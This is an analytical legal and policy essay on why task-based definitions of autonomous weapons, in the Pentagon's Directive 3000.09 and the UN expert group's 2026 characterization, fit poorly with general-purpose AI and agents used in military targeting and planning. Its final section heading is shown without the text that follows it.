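# Defining autonomy by task: why the method fails for general-purpose AI in military planning and targeting

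## How autonomy in weapons came to be defined by task

Most governments and lawyers now define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages (attacks) targets without human intervention. Such weapons predate the debate about them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them with no operator input during the engagement, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Under nearly all the definitions in those talks and in national policy, a system is autonomous if it performs certain named tasks by itself. These are task-based definitions, though some writers call them function-based.

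Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence outside of weapons. Headquarters staff use it to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, and a person approves the result. A task-based definition of autonomous weapons usually excludes this software, however much work it does. Whether it should be excluded depends on how much has already been decided by the time the person approves, and judging that requires knowing the steps that lead to a strike.

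### From an aim to a strike

Armed forces usually pick targets through a targeting cycle, which runs from setting aims to striking and then checking the damage. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff use nearly the same headings. In a hypothetical case, an enemy division is shelling a coastal town, and its ammunition passes through a depot of four sheds in a walled yard, two hundred metres from a row of houses.

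The cycle begins with the commander's intent and guidance. In this example, the commander wants the enemy's guns to run short of shells within ten days. The alliance's political council has approved ammunition supply as one of the target sets, which are broad groups of connected objects. People make these choices, but software can draft the guidance or summarize the reports behind it. Even that may have some influence, because a commander who has just read that shells are the enemy's weak point is less likely to ask for attacks on fuel.

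The depot first appears in the second phase, target development. Analysts study how shells travel from the railhead to the guns and look for the places where a strike would have the most effect. Someone then has to find the sheds using satellite pictures, intercepted calls or the movement of lorries at night. The staff open a file that records what the depot is, where it stands, what it does and why it matters, and they add the depot to a list of candidate targets. Intelligence staff check the file for accuracy. A Target Validation Board then decides whether attacking the depot would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. The force commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. If the board agrees, the depot goes on the joint target list. If the site turned out to be a clinic, it would go on the no-strike list instead.

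Software can do much of the work of preparing a file for the board. Image-recognition programs find the lorries, other tools match the pictures to phone records, and a language model can write the file. Judging how far to trust a source is harder to automate. The board still makes the decision, but it relies on the file rather than on direct observation of the depot.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match a weapon to the depot and estimate the harm to people nearby. Computers have helped with this kind of arithmetic for decades, but the inputs require judgements about how many people sleep in the row of houses and whether the shells will cause a second explosion. A planner can make these judgements or take them from a machine.

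The commander then ranks the depot against other targets and approves the joint prioritized target list, which in NATO's system is a formal order to the subordinate commands to engage. In military terms, this approval is the decision to strike. The commander may also cancel the strike or attach a condition, such as striking at an hour when the road is empty. A program can propose the ranking, and if the list is long, the commander may look closely at only a few entries.

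The fifth phase is mission planning and execution. The air command writes its orders and a crew takes off. Before releasing the bomb, the crew needs positive identification, which NATO describes as reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective. The bomb then steers itself to coordinates that people set in advance. It does not choose between targets, and states in the Geneva talks widely regard such weapons as outside the definition. The last phase is assessment. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and count the roofs still standing, but the staff have to judge whether the guns have stopped firing, and their judgment informs the next round of guidance.

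Suppose that on the night of the strike a dozen lorries leave the yard with the shells on board. There is no time for the full six-phase process, so the staff use dynamic targeting, a compressed version for targets that appear too late for the full one. They could send an aircraft and have a person choose each lorry. Or they could launch a munition that circles over the road, compares what its sensor detects with a stored profile of an ammunition lorry, and dives on whatever matches. That munition is an autonomous weapon by any mainstream definition. Israel's Harpy already works this way against radars. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, explains that a crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy then searches for emissions, checks them against a library of hostile signatures and attacks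 a confirmed match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting.

In the attack on the lorries, people chose the kind of target, the stretch of road and the hour, and the machine chose the lorry. In the attack on the depot, a machine may have found the sheds, written the case for striking them, matched them to a bomb and proposed their priority, and people approved each result. Only the attack on the lorries counts as autonomous. This distinction is reasonable because nobody reviewed the munition's choice of lorry before it exploded, whereas a board, a commander and an aircrew could each have refused to strike the depot. How much the distinction matters in practice depends on whether they knew enough to refuse.

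Sari draws a legal lesson from the same sequence. In military usage, selecting a target means narrowing a pool of candidates through successive filters (political, operational, legal) until a few remain. Militaries already use AI tools at every stage, though no existing system runs the whole process. Even a Harpy performs only the last part of the selection, because people have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, built the signature library and set how close a match must be. On this account, "select" is an odd basis for a definition, because people and machines share the selecting both in the weapon that the definition covers and in the staff work that it leaves out.

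### Where the method came from

The practice of describing automation task by task predates the weapons debate. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the functions into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree. They also observed that automation changes the work left to people and can place new demands on them.

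Under this scheme, automation in the depot strike is high for gathering and analysing information, moderate for choosing the action and low for carrying it out.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, brought a similar method to Geneva. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to a meeting of government experts, defined autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The statement does not mention the earlier model, so direct influence is hard to show. Two years later, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) reduced the four functions to two. "Select" now covered searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and "attack" covered every use of force that follows. The US Defense Department's directive has the same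 pair, with "engage" in place of "attack", and a June 2026 draft before the UN's expert group adds "identify".

The psychologists' model grades each function separately, whereas these definitions class a weapon only as autonomous or not. It counts as autonomous only if it can both select and attack targets without human intervention. A headquarters that has automated almost everything except the final approval is therefore classed the same as one that works with paper maps.

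Drafters had sound reasons for accepting a task-based definition. One reason was that it does not depend on the technology. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026 version) applies the definition to both crude and complex devices, including mines, with or without AI. Drafters therefore do not have to define intelligence or separate "highly automated" from "autonomous", a distinction that many experts thought had little technical meaning. An earlier ICRC statement, *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, proposed the degree of human control as the yardstick rather than technological sophistication. A task-based rule should also go out of date slowly, because a new kind of sensor or chip does not change what it means to attack something.

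Focusing on the critical functions also keeps the subject manageable. Modern weapons automate navigation, flight control, communications and fault detection, and hardly anyone objects. The ICRC wanted to isolate the functions that raise legal and ethical problems, which mostly concern the use of force. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If a machine picks the target after launch, it is unclear who has verified it.

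The definition was also useful in practice because it covered weapons already in service. States could study how armed forces controlled those weapons, for instance by limiting a missile-defence gun to incoming projectiles, or by confining it to a fixed area with an operator who could switch it off.

The definition also suited the machines of its time. At an expert meeting that the ICRC held in March 2014, participants noted that civilian robots were incapable of complex decision-making and could work only in the simplest and most predictable situations. Weapons with autonomous critical functions existed, but they performed narrow tasks. The plausible way for a machine to take over a decision to kill was as a weapon that found a target and fired at it. It was reasonable for drafters to leave out software that could analyze a week's intelligence and propose and justify a list of targets, because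 such software was not a near prospect.

Staff software did exist, but it was called a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally takes. The ICRC's 2026 paper leaves such systems out of its scope, although its summary lists the integration of AI into targeting among the trends that risk eroding existing legal limits. Sari defends treating these systems separately from weapons because a weapon applies force and so comes under the law on weapons, while at least one human decision separates a decision-support system's output from any physical effect. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the long focus on weapons, which come at the end of the targeting process, has overshadowed other uses of AI that might matter more. They are wary even of the word "support" because it implies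 that the software strengthens the human role, when it may weaken it.

Sari's legal distinction is hard to fault within its scope, but one of his practical arguments also supports the opposing view. He expects autonomous weapons to perform only the last few selection tasks, because a munition carries far less computing power and data than a headquarters has. If he is right, machines can take over the larger part of selection at headquarters, which the definitions leave out.

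### Software without a fixed task

Many decision-support systems are simple. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed follows a rule and always gives the same answer for the same figures. Systems that learn from data are less transparent, but the older ones still have a definite task. Developers build an image classifier by choosing a set of labels (lorry, tank, radar) and training the program on large numbers of labelled pictures. The classifier then attaches one of those labels, usually with a score, to any new picture. Project Maven, a US military programme, applies software of this kind to drone video and satellite imagery. A vehicle classifier only labels vehicles, so evaluators can measure how often it mistakes a bus for a lorry, and a lawyer can identify the step of the targeting cycle where it is used.

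A general-purpose model has no such built-in job. The usual type is a large language model, a network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. The user sets the task with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, often with documents attached. One prompt might have the model condense forty intelligence reports about the coast to a page. With a different prompt, the same model can return a ranked list of suspected ammunition stores, or draft several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, for the commander to choose from. Such a model is harder to test than a classifier because evaluators can try only a sample of the prompts that a staff officer might write.

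It also causes problems for a definition based on tasks, because someone has to be able to identify the tasks. Suppose the forty reports mention thirty sites and the one-page summary mentions five. The summary has removed twenty-five sites from consideration, though nobody asked the model to select anything.

Defenders of task-based definitions can fairly reply that the definition applies to the whole system as assembled and switched on, regardless of what the model inside it could do elsewhere. A model connected to a launcher is therefore part of an autonomous weapon unless a person between them chooses the target. This settles the launcher case but does not help with the twenty-five sites, which that person may never hear about.

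The difficulty grows with agents. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as a database or a mapping program, so it can carry out a series of steps by itself. The model sends a request to a tool, ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, and the model continues until the job is done. An agent told to prepare the depot for the validation board might search the image archive, check the no-strike list, run the blast estimate and fill in the file. Four people might once have done those jobs, and any of them could have noticed something odd.

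The person is left with approval, which can mean very different things. Sari notes that some automated processes inform a decision that remains open, while others reduce the operator's role to confirming. Approval can go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly weighing contrary evidence. A legal adviser shows this bias if she notices washing on a line outside one of the depot's sheds but disregards it because the file gives a high confidence score. Approval can also go wrong through rubber-stamping, which means formally approving something without judging it independently. The two often occur together, but they are separate faults. A board with one hour to review sixty files will rubber-stamp most of them, however sceptical its members are.

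None of this shows from the outside. Nadibaidze and her colleagues concede that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force, and a published procedure with a human signature at the end is compatible with careful review and with none. To find out whether a definition puts a given use of AI in the right place, one has to ask four things about it:

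1. Which tasks in the targeting cycle did the machine perform?
2. What did the person decide, and on what information that did not come from the machine?
3. How do the existing definitions classify the arrangement?
4. Does that label fit what the machine and the person actually did?

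## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The US Department of Defense has governed autonomy in its weapons since 2012 under Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive's definitions have since spread into news coverage and the contracts of AI companies that sell to the Pentagon. The directive sorts weapons into categories and sets who must approve each kind. It does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters at a briefing that Breaking Defense covered. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also corrects news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

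### What the text defines

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ..." with no operator intervening again. The category covers operator-supervised weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves but allow a person to step in and end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship's missile-defence gun with a sailor watching the display is an example.

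A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided that the operator keeps control over selecting targets.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select targets, and as semi-autonomous if someone *intends* it to engage only targets a person has selected, so some weapons meet both definitions. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive described a procedure in which an operator makes the final decision on each target, as Noah Tan recounts in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Approval depends on intent, so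 a semi-autonomous weapon needs the most senior level of review only if it has a mode in which someone intends it to work autonomously. This rule is workable for a drone because engineers build its modes and can list them.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive then depends largely on what counts as a selected target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, which caused confusion. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 text, calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the reissue. A specific target group is now "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. A class or type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who picks out six tanks by a bridge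 has selected a target group, but one who orders an attack on any tank of that model in the valley has left the selection to the machine.

All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define that phrase. According to Tan, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and an autonomous weapon that has passed review may attack with nobody in the loop. This contradicts a Defense Department official's statement to NOTUS, reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

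The standard does come with engineering requirements. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show a trained operator clearly what the system is doing and how to switch it off. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Scharre points out that the limit on area is new, and the department can no longer field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

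The most demanding requirement is senior review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or intended targets requires new approval. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, and non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can learn little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09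 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

Finally, the directive lists exclusions, including cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed vehicles. In 2023 the drafters added "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". This clause most plainly excludes headquarters software, though it looks redundant in a directive about weapon systems. The directive does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms.

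### Tanks that scatter and drones that lose their link

Tan gives a hard case for the target-group clause. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, even inside a fixed area, and suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

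At launch the operator had selected a discrete group, so the strike was semi-autonomous. Whether it remains so depends on how the drones recognise a tank. If some sensor has followed each vehicle since the order, the drones are still attacking the tanks that the operator chose, and the strike is still semi-autonomous. If they search the woods for anything resembling a tank of that model, they are selecting targets by type, which the definition of semi-autonomous rules out. The strike has then become autonomous, although nobody has changed the order or the software. Limiting the area does not solve this, because a swarm that stays within one square kilometre can still attack a tank from another unit.

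The definition is less fragile than the example suggests. Reviewers can classify the swarm before a battle by asking whether it searches, turns back or calls the operator when it can no longer match vehicles to the formation. Its designers will have had to decide this already. A swarm that searches has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review. The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group must remain. It is also unclear, as Tan says, whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would answer for an unlawful strike on a stray tank. Both gaps look fixable, and Tan wants an update to the definitions rather than an overhaul.

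Two weapons from the war in Ukraine can be used to test the directive's wording, though it binds neither army. Russia deployed the first, the V2U, in February 2025. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on. It reportedly works without a radio link and can use AI to find, select and attack a target alone. If so, it is clearly an autonomous weapon under the directive, and an American version would need both rounds of approval because it attacks rather than defends.

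The facts about Russia's V2U drone are in doubt. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A captured V2U would show what the weapon can do more readily than what its crew told it to attack. That instruction matters because the directive classifies a drone told to attack one particular bridge differently from one told to attack any tank.

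In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own vision software, and detonate on impact. This fits the directive's semi-autonomous category fairly well, because the aircraft on one airfield are a discrete group and the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify and prioritise targets.

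A drone that loses its link before the operator has chosen a target would be harder to classify. The 2012 text required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that no operator had previously selected. The 2023 text has no such rule. Its general definitions lead to nearly the same result, since a drone built to continue and choose a bomber to attack by itself has an autonomous mode and needs review, but the reader has to infer this. The wording therefore mostly works for weapons, and a sentence or two would fix it where it is unclear.

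### A planning model, clause by clause

In the ammunition depot strike example, a general-purpose model proposes the target, ranks it and drafts the courses of action, and people approve each result.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On the ordinary reading, that excludes the model, which has no warhead and no connection to one. CSIS's Bondar and Mande disagree with that reading. They describe the directive's test as "functional, not physical" and want software that selects targets and commands weapons to count as an autonomous weapon itself. We can assume for the sake of argument that the exclusion does not apply to the model.

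The words "once activated" suggest a moment of launch, after which the weapon operates without human input. A model that answers one prompt at a time has no such moment. An agent comes closer to having one, since it can carry out many steps after a single instruction.

Whether the model can "select" a target depends on the edition of the directive. The 2012 edition defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", while the 2023 edition defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". If the model proposes the depot as a target, the commander still determines whether to engage it, but it is much harder to deny that the model has identified a target for engagement. The drafters may not have intended a change in meaning, and Scharre, who commented only on the changes he thought most significant, did not mention this one. Read literally, though,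 the current definition of selection describes what planning software does.

The model does not meet the "engage" condition, because an aircrew engages the target. It also fails the condition that no operator intervene further, because the board, the commander and the crew all come between the model's list and the strike. The directive sets no minimum for an intervention, so a click after two seconds counts as much as an afternoon spent reviewing the file. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which describes the pilot but hardly the staff officer who typed the prompt.

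The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists almost everything the model does: identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritising them. If the department's lawyers treated the model, the aircraft and the bomb as a single weapon system, that system would be semi-autonomous, because a person still decides which targets to select. Semi-autonomous weapons do not go to the under secretaries for senior review, so the model avoids that review whether it is treated as part of a weapon or not as a weapon at all.

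If the model were part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive would require realistic testing and trained operators, and the relevant staff would have to be able to audit and explain the model's technology and data sources. The directive imposes none of these obligations when the model is used as headquarters software.

Similarly, the standard of human judgment governs the design of weapons, so it does not cover the model. The bomb that hits the depot meets the standard easily, because nothing in its design prevents the commander from exercising judgment. The standard does not test whether the file left the commander much to judge, because that is not a property of the bomb.

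### A task that changes with the prompt

A general-purpose model would still cause problems for the directive if the Pentagon amended it to list target nomination and ranking as reviewable tasks.

The directive's main reviews take place before a weapon enters formal development and again before fielding. Reviewers examine the missions, surroundings and targets its makers intend. The method depends on units later using the weapon as intended, which they mostly will with a missile. To make an anti-ship missile hunt lorries, engineers have to give it a new seeker or new software, and the directive's clause on modified weapons then applies.

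The user of a general-purpose model chooses its task, and does so after the model has been reviewed. A staff officer can have the model summarise the forty reports about the coast in the morning, then tell it in the afternoon to rank the ammunition stores in them. The model's use has changed from background reading to a central part of the targeting cycle, although nobody has bought, modified or fielded anything in between. A review held a year earlier could only have classified the model by what its buyers expected to do with it.

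Neither "can" nor "intended" in the definitions solves this problem. A test of what a model can do would cover every general-purpose model in the department, including one used to draft leave rosters, because any of them can rank targets on request. If the test is instead what people intend the model to do, it has to track the intentions of whoever is using it.

The directive's testing requirements are hard to apply to general-purpose AI for the same reason. The directive incorporates the department's AI principles, under which AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within those uses. For weapons, testers must also identify any new operating states created by a software change. A loitering munition might have a handful of states, such as searching, tracking and diving, but nobody could list the equivalent for every job a headquarters might give a language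 model in a year.

Policy is meanwhile moving towards wider use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI across the national security agencies, calls for frontier models to be "broadly available" to agency staff without delay, and for agencies to share AI tools "to support multiple missions where possible". The same passage requires the tools to be "optimized for their intended use", which is hard to reconcile with using one tool for many missions.

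### The reply from technology neutrality

Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had assigned the 2023 update, told NOTUS that its drafters made the directive adaptable to new technologies. The definitions support his claim because they aren't limited to any method of computing, so they cover a language model connected to a launcher as they would any other software. If engineers install such a model in a weapon that has already passed the review, and the change to its algorithms takes it outside what the reviewers approved, the weapon must go through the review again.

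The checks continue after purchase. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct US military operations, must ensure that nobody employs or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories without specific approval. "Employs" is broad enough to cover changing a prompt. A unit that told the model aboard a semi-autonomous drone to start choosing its own targets without approval would breach the directive, even if it changed no code. For anything that carries a weapon, this largely answers the argument that defining autonomy by task fails because a general-purpose model's task isn't fixed.

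The directive also covers planning to some extent. Before an autonomous weapon enters development, reviewers must verify that its design allows for human judgment in the planning its makers envisage. Scharre notes that this requirement is new. If a headquarters model chose where a swarm would search for targets, the swarm's review could therefore consider that model too.

Defenders of the directive say it was never meant to cover models that do not select and engage targets. Its purpose is to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks something its users did not intend to attack. Staff work has other safeguards: the validation board, the legal adviser and the commander's responsibility under the law of war. Defenders also see nothing unusual in a tool whose task changes during the day. Staff officers use the same spreadsheet program for leave rosters and target lists, and a captain may summarise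 reports in the morning and nominate targets in the afternoon. No one thinks either should need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If these officials had to review every model that might one day rank targets, they would have less time to review weapons that can kill without human approval.

The defenders' argument is persuasive about weapons. It also rebuts the charge that the directive mislabels the planning model, because "not a weapon system" is a fair description of it. But the defenders have not explained who would notice when the model's task changes. The combatant commanders' duty concerns weapons. The directive also makes acquisition officials document why a weapon is exempt from the senior review, a step that Scharre likens to a box on a form, but this requirement doesn't apply to software that the department buys for general office use.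 No provision of the directive gives anyone a reason to check when the staff officer switches from summarising with the model to ranking with it.

The comparison with the spreadsheet and the captain is also weaker than it first appears. A spreadsheet sorts by values that a person entered and can explain. The captain can say which sites he left out and why, and his superiors can hold him accountable for those choices. A language model may supply the values, the ranking and the justification, and the officer who approves the list may have no other source for any of them. This is a difference of degree, and it would shrink if staff had to check each entry against the original reports.

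The directive's glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Suppose that the model's file describes a clinic as a depot and the commander approves the strike. The bomb hits the building that the commander meant it to hit. A lawyer could argue that this was still an unintended engagement because the commander never meant to attack a clinic, and the argument might well succeed. But the directive's testing rules are about whether weapons work, and this weapon worked perfectly.

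Technology neutrality also depends on knowing where the system ends. If headquarters software sends each approved target straight to a munition, an official could treat the software and the munition as one weapon system or as two. Either way, the officer's approval makes it semi-autonomous, however little that officer knows. The directive provides no occasion, once the software is in use, for someone to establish what it is now doing and what the approving officer knows independently of it, and this is a bigger problem than the words "select and engage".

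### The update due in September 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretary of defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to the directive, and requires him to review it every year after that. The memorandum is often described as ordering only a review. Its stated purposes are to keep pace with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to ensure that the systems adopted respect the chain of command. It does not tell him to change the directive's definitions or extend it to planning software.

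Others urged the drafters to take up the question. Tan argued that "agentic warfare" has no clear place in the directive. The company Scale AI uses the term for agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Bondar and Mande proposed a new definition that would include the software. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked in a letter about the directive how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

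Three months after the deadline, there is no public sign of a revised directive, and the 2023 text remains the latest known version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the department's timetable for a new headquarters to run its drone programmes but does not mention a revised directive. This is weak evidence that the revision is unfinished, because the department could have finished the work without publishing it. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but notifying the committees does not make the change public. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

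Congress may act before the Pentagon publishes anything. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 June, that would write the senior review and the standard of human judgment into law. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS highlights a provision more directly relevant to headquarters software, which would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the standard from weapon design to strike planning, although the bill does not define such judgment. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but tells it to update the directive, taking many of the same issues into account. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense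 Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee.

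## The characterization agreed by UN experts in September 2026

The Pentagon's directive binds only the US armed forces. The nearest thing to an international definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts that holds talks in Geneva. Paragraph 25 of the Group's report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, adopted by consensus in early September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. The Dutch government, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed to the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates call the paragraph a "working characterization" because it identifies the systems under discussion without settling a legal definition.

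Paragraph 25 keeps the task-based method but differs from the directive in two ways that matter for general-purpose AI. Its characterization does not depend on what a weapon's makers intend, and it describes the system so loosely that software far from the launcher may count as part of it.

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The characterization's opening sentence, which Aurel Sari analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), starts with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination has to include a weapon, so a language model on a headquarters server does not qualify by itself, even if it proposes targets. The components can be sensors, computers, launchers or radio links, and they do not have to be in the same casing.

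This combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It needs all three capabilities, and engaging means using force, so the characterization excludes a drone that finds and chooses vehicles but can only photograph them.

The words "in a way that results in loss of life" were a late addition. On 31 August the Chair had offered "with lethal force", because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without a reference to lethality. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that afternoon's session, records the debate. (The transcript was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record, so its sense is more reliable than its exact words.) Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon caused a civilian to lose a limb rather than die. Brazil's delegate preferred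 "physical force", and Switzerland's wanted simply "force". Under sub-paragraph (b), a system stays within the characterization even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects, although the adopted phrase sounds as if it requires a death.

Finally, the combination must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Like the directive, the characterization sets no minimum for what counts as an intervention.

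Under sub-paragraph (a), a system remains autonomous even if people have designed or programmed a set of potential targets or the characteristics of those targets. The characterization therefore covers the munition that circles over the road with a stored profile of an ammunition lorry. It excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets, so it does not cover the bomb that steers itself to the depot. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing session, the Chair explained before the Group adopted the paragraph that a "specific group" is one that these people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they identified. A class of targets within which the system makes its own choice does not count. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of a target group makes almost the same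 distinction.

Sub-paragraph (c) leaves the whole characterization open to later revision.

### How the wording changed

The Group worked from successive drafts that the Chair circulated as a "rolling text". Sari traces most of the changes, and the December 2025 wording appears in the Group's *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025).

| Version | Tasks named | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | identify, select and engage | or "support the accomplishment of these tasks" |
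| November 2024 | identify and/or select, and engage | "integrated combination"; no support clause |
| May 2025 | select and engage | the Chair treats identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 | identify, select and engage | "functionally integrated combination"; target parameters set by a person do not exclude a system |
| June 2026 | identify, select and engage | "functionally integrated" components; a person's choice of the specific target does exclude it |
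| September 2026 | identifying, selecting and engaging | "operating together"; "capable of"; loss of life |

The August 2024 version is the most relevant to planning software. Read literally, a system that can "support" identifying and selecting targets could include decision-support tools, such as a model that drafts a target list. Whatever the reason, the Group dropped the clause within three months, and none of the later drafts that Sari describes restored it.

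The argument over "identify" was about loopholes. If a definition requires a system to perform every task listed, the system falls outside it when a person performs any one of them. In November 2024, some delegations therefore wanted "and/or" between the tasks. Others wanted "and" because they feared regulating weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. In May 2025, the Chair tried to end the dispute by deleting "identify", arguing that nobody can select a target without first identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter formula. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting and that merging them blurred the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

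The ICRC then proposed restoring the word "identify", although its own earlier definition had treated identifying as part of selecting. It suggested that a system identifies when it searches its surroundings and checks any person or object it finds against a stored profile. The December text restored the word without this definition. The Group then added sub-paragraph (a) in stages, partly to stop states from arguing that a weapon is not autonomous because a person wrote the profile.

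The phrase "functionally integrated" remained in the text until 31 August, when the Chair replaced it with "operate together". He told delegates that the simpler words had the same meaning and would be easier to translate.

### Capability, not purpose

The same redraft briefly removed the word "can", describing components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage. Ireland's delegate warned that this wording could refer to what a system is for rather than what it might do. The British, Russian, Pakistani and American delegates also asked to restore "can", and the Chair had agreed by the end of the afternoon.

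China's delegate proposed narrowing the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Otherwise, he argued, it might cover a device that only marks or illuminates targets, because in extreme circumstances the device could hit someone. In response, the Chair gave the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but which armies also found excellent against tanks. He added that designers' intentions are often unclear and that users do not always respect them.

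On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that "is capable of" applies to the whole sentence, including the manner of engagement, and that the characterization does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function. The Group had considered proposals to base it on these and had not adopted them. When he invited comments, only Türkiye's delegate spoke, mainly to reserve his country's position on other matters. The chair's statement is good evidence of how the people who accepted the characterization understood it, although it is not part of the adopted text and states that dislike it can say so in later negotiations.

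Unlike the Pentagon's rule, a test of capability covers a drone whose fully automatic mode nobody intends to use. It does not cover a general-purpose model used to draft leave rosters, because the capability has to belong to a combination that includes a weapon. Once someone connects a model to launchers, though, what the combination can do depends on prompts and settings that a user can change in seconds.

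### Selection as a process, and the duty to verify

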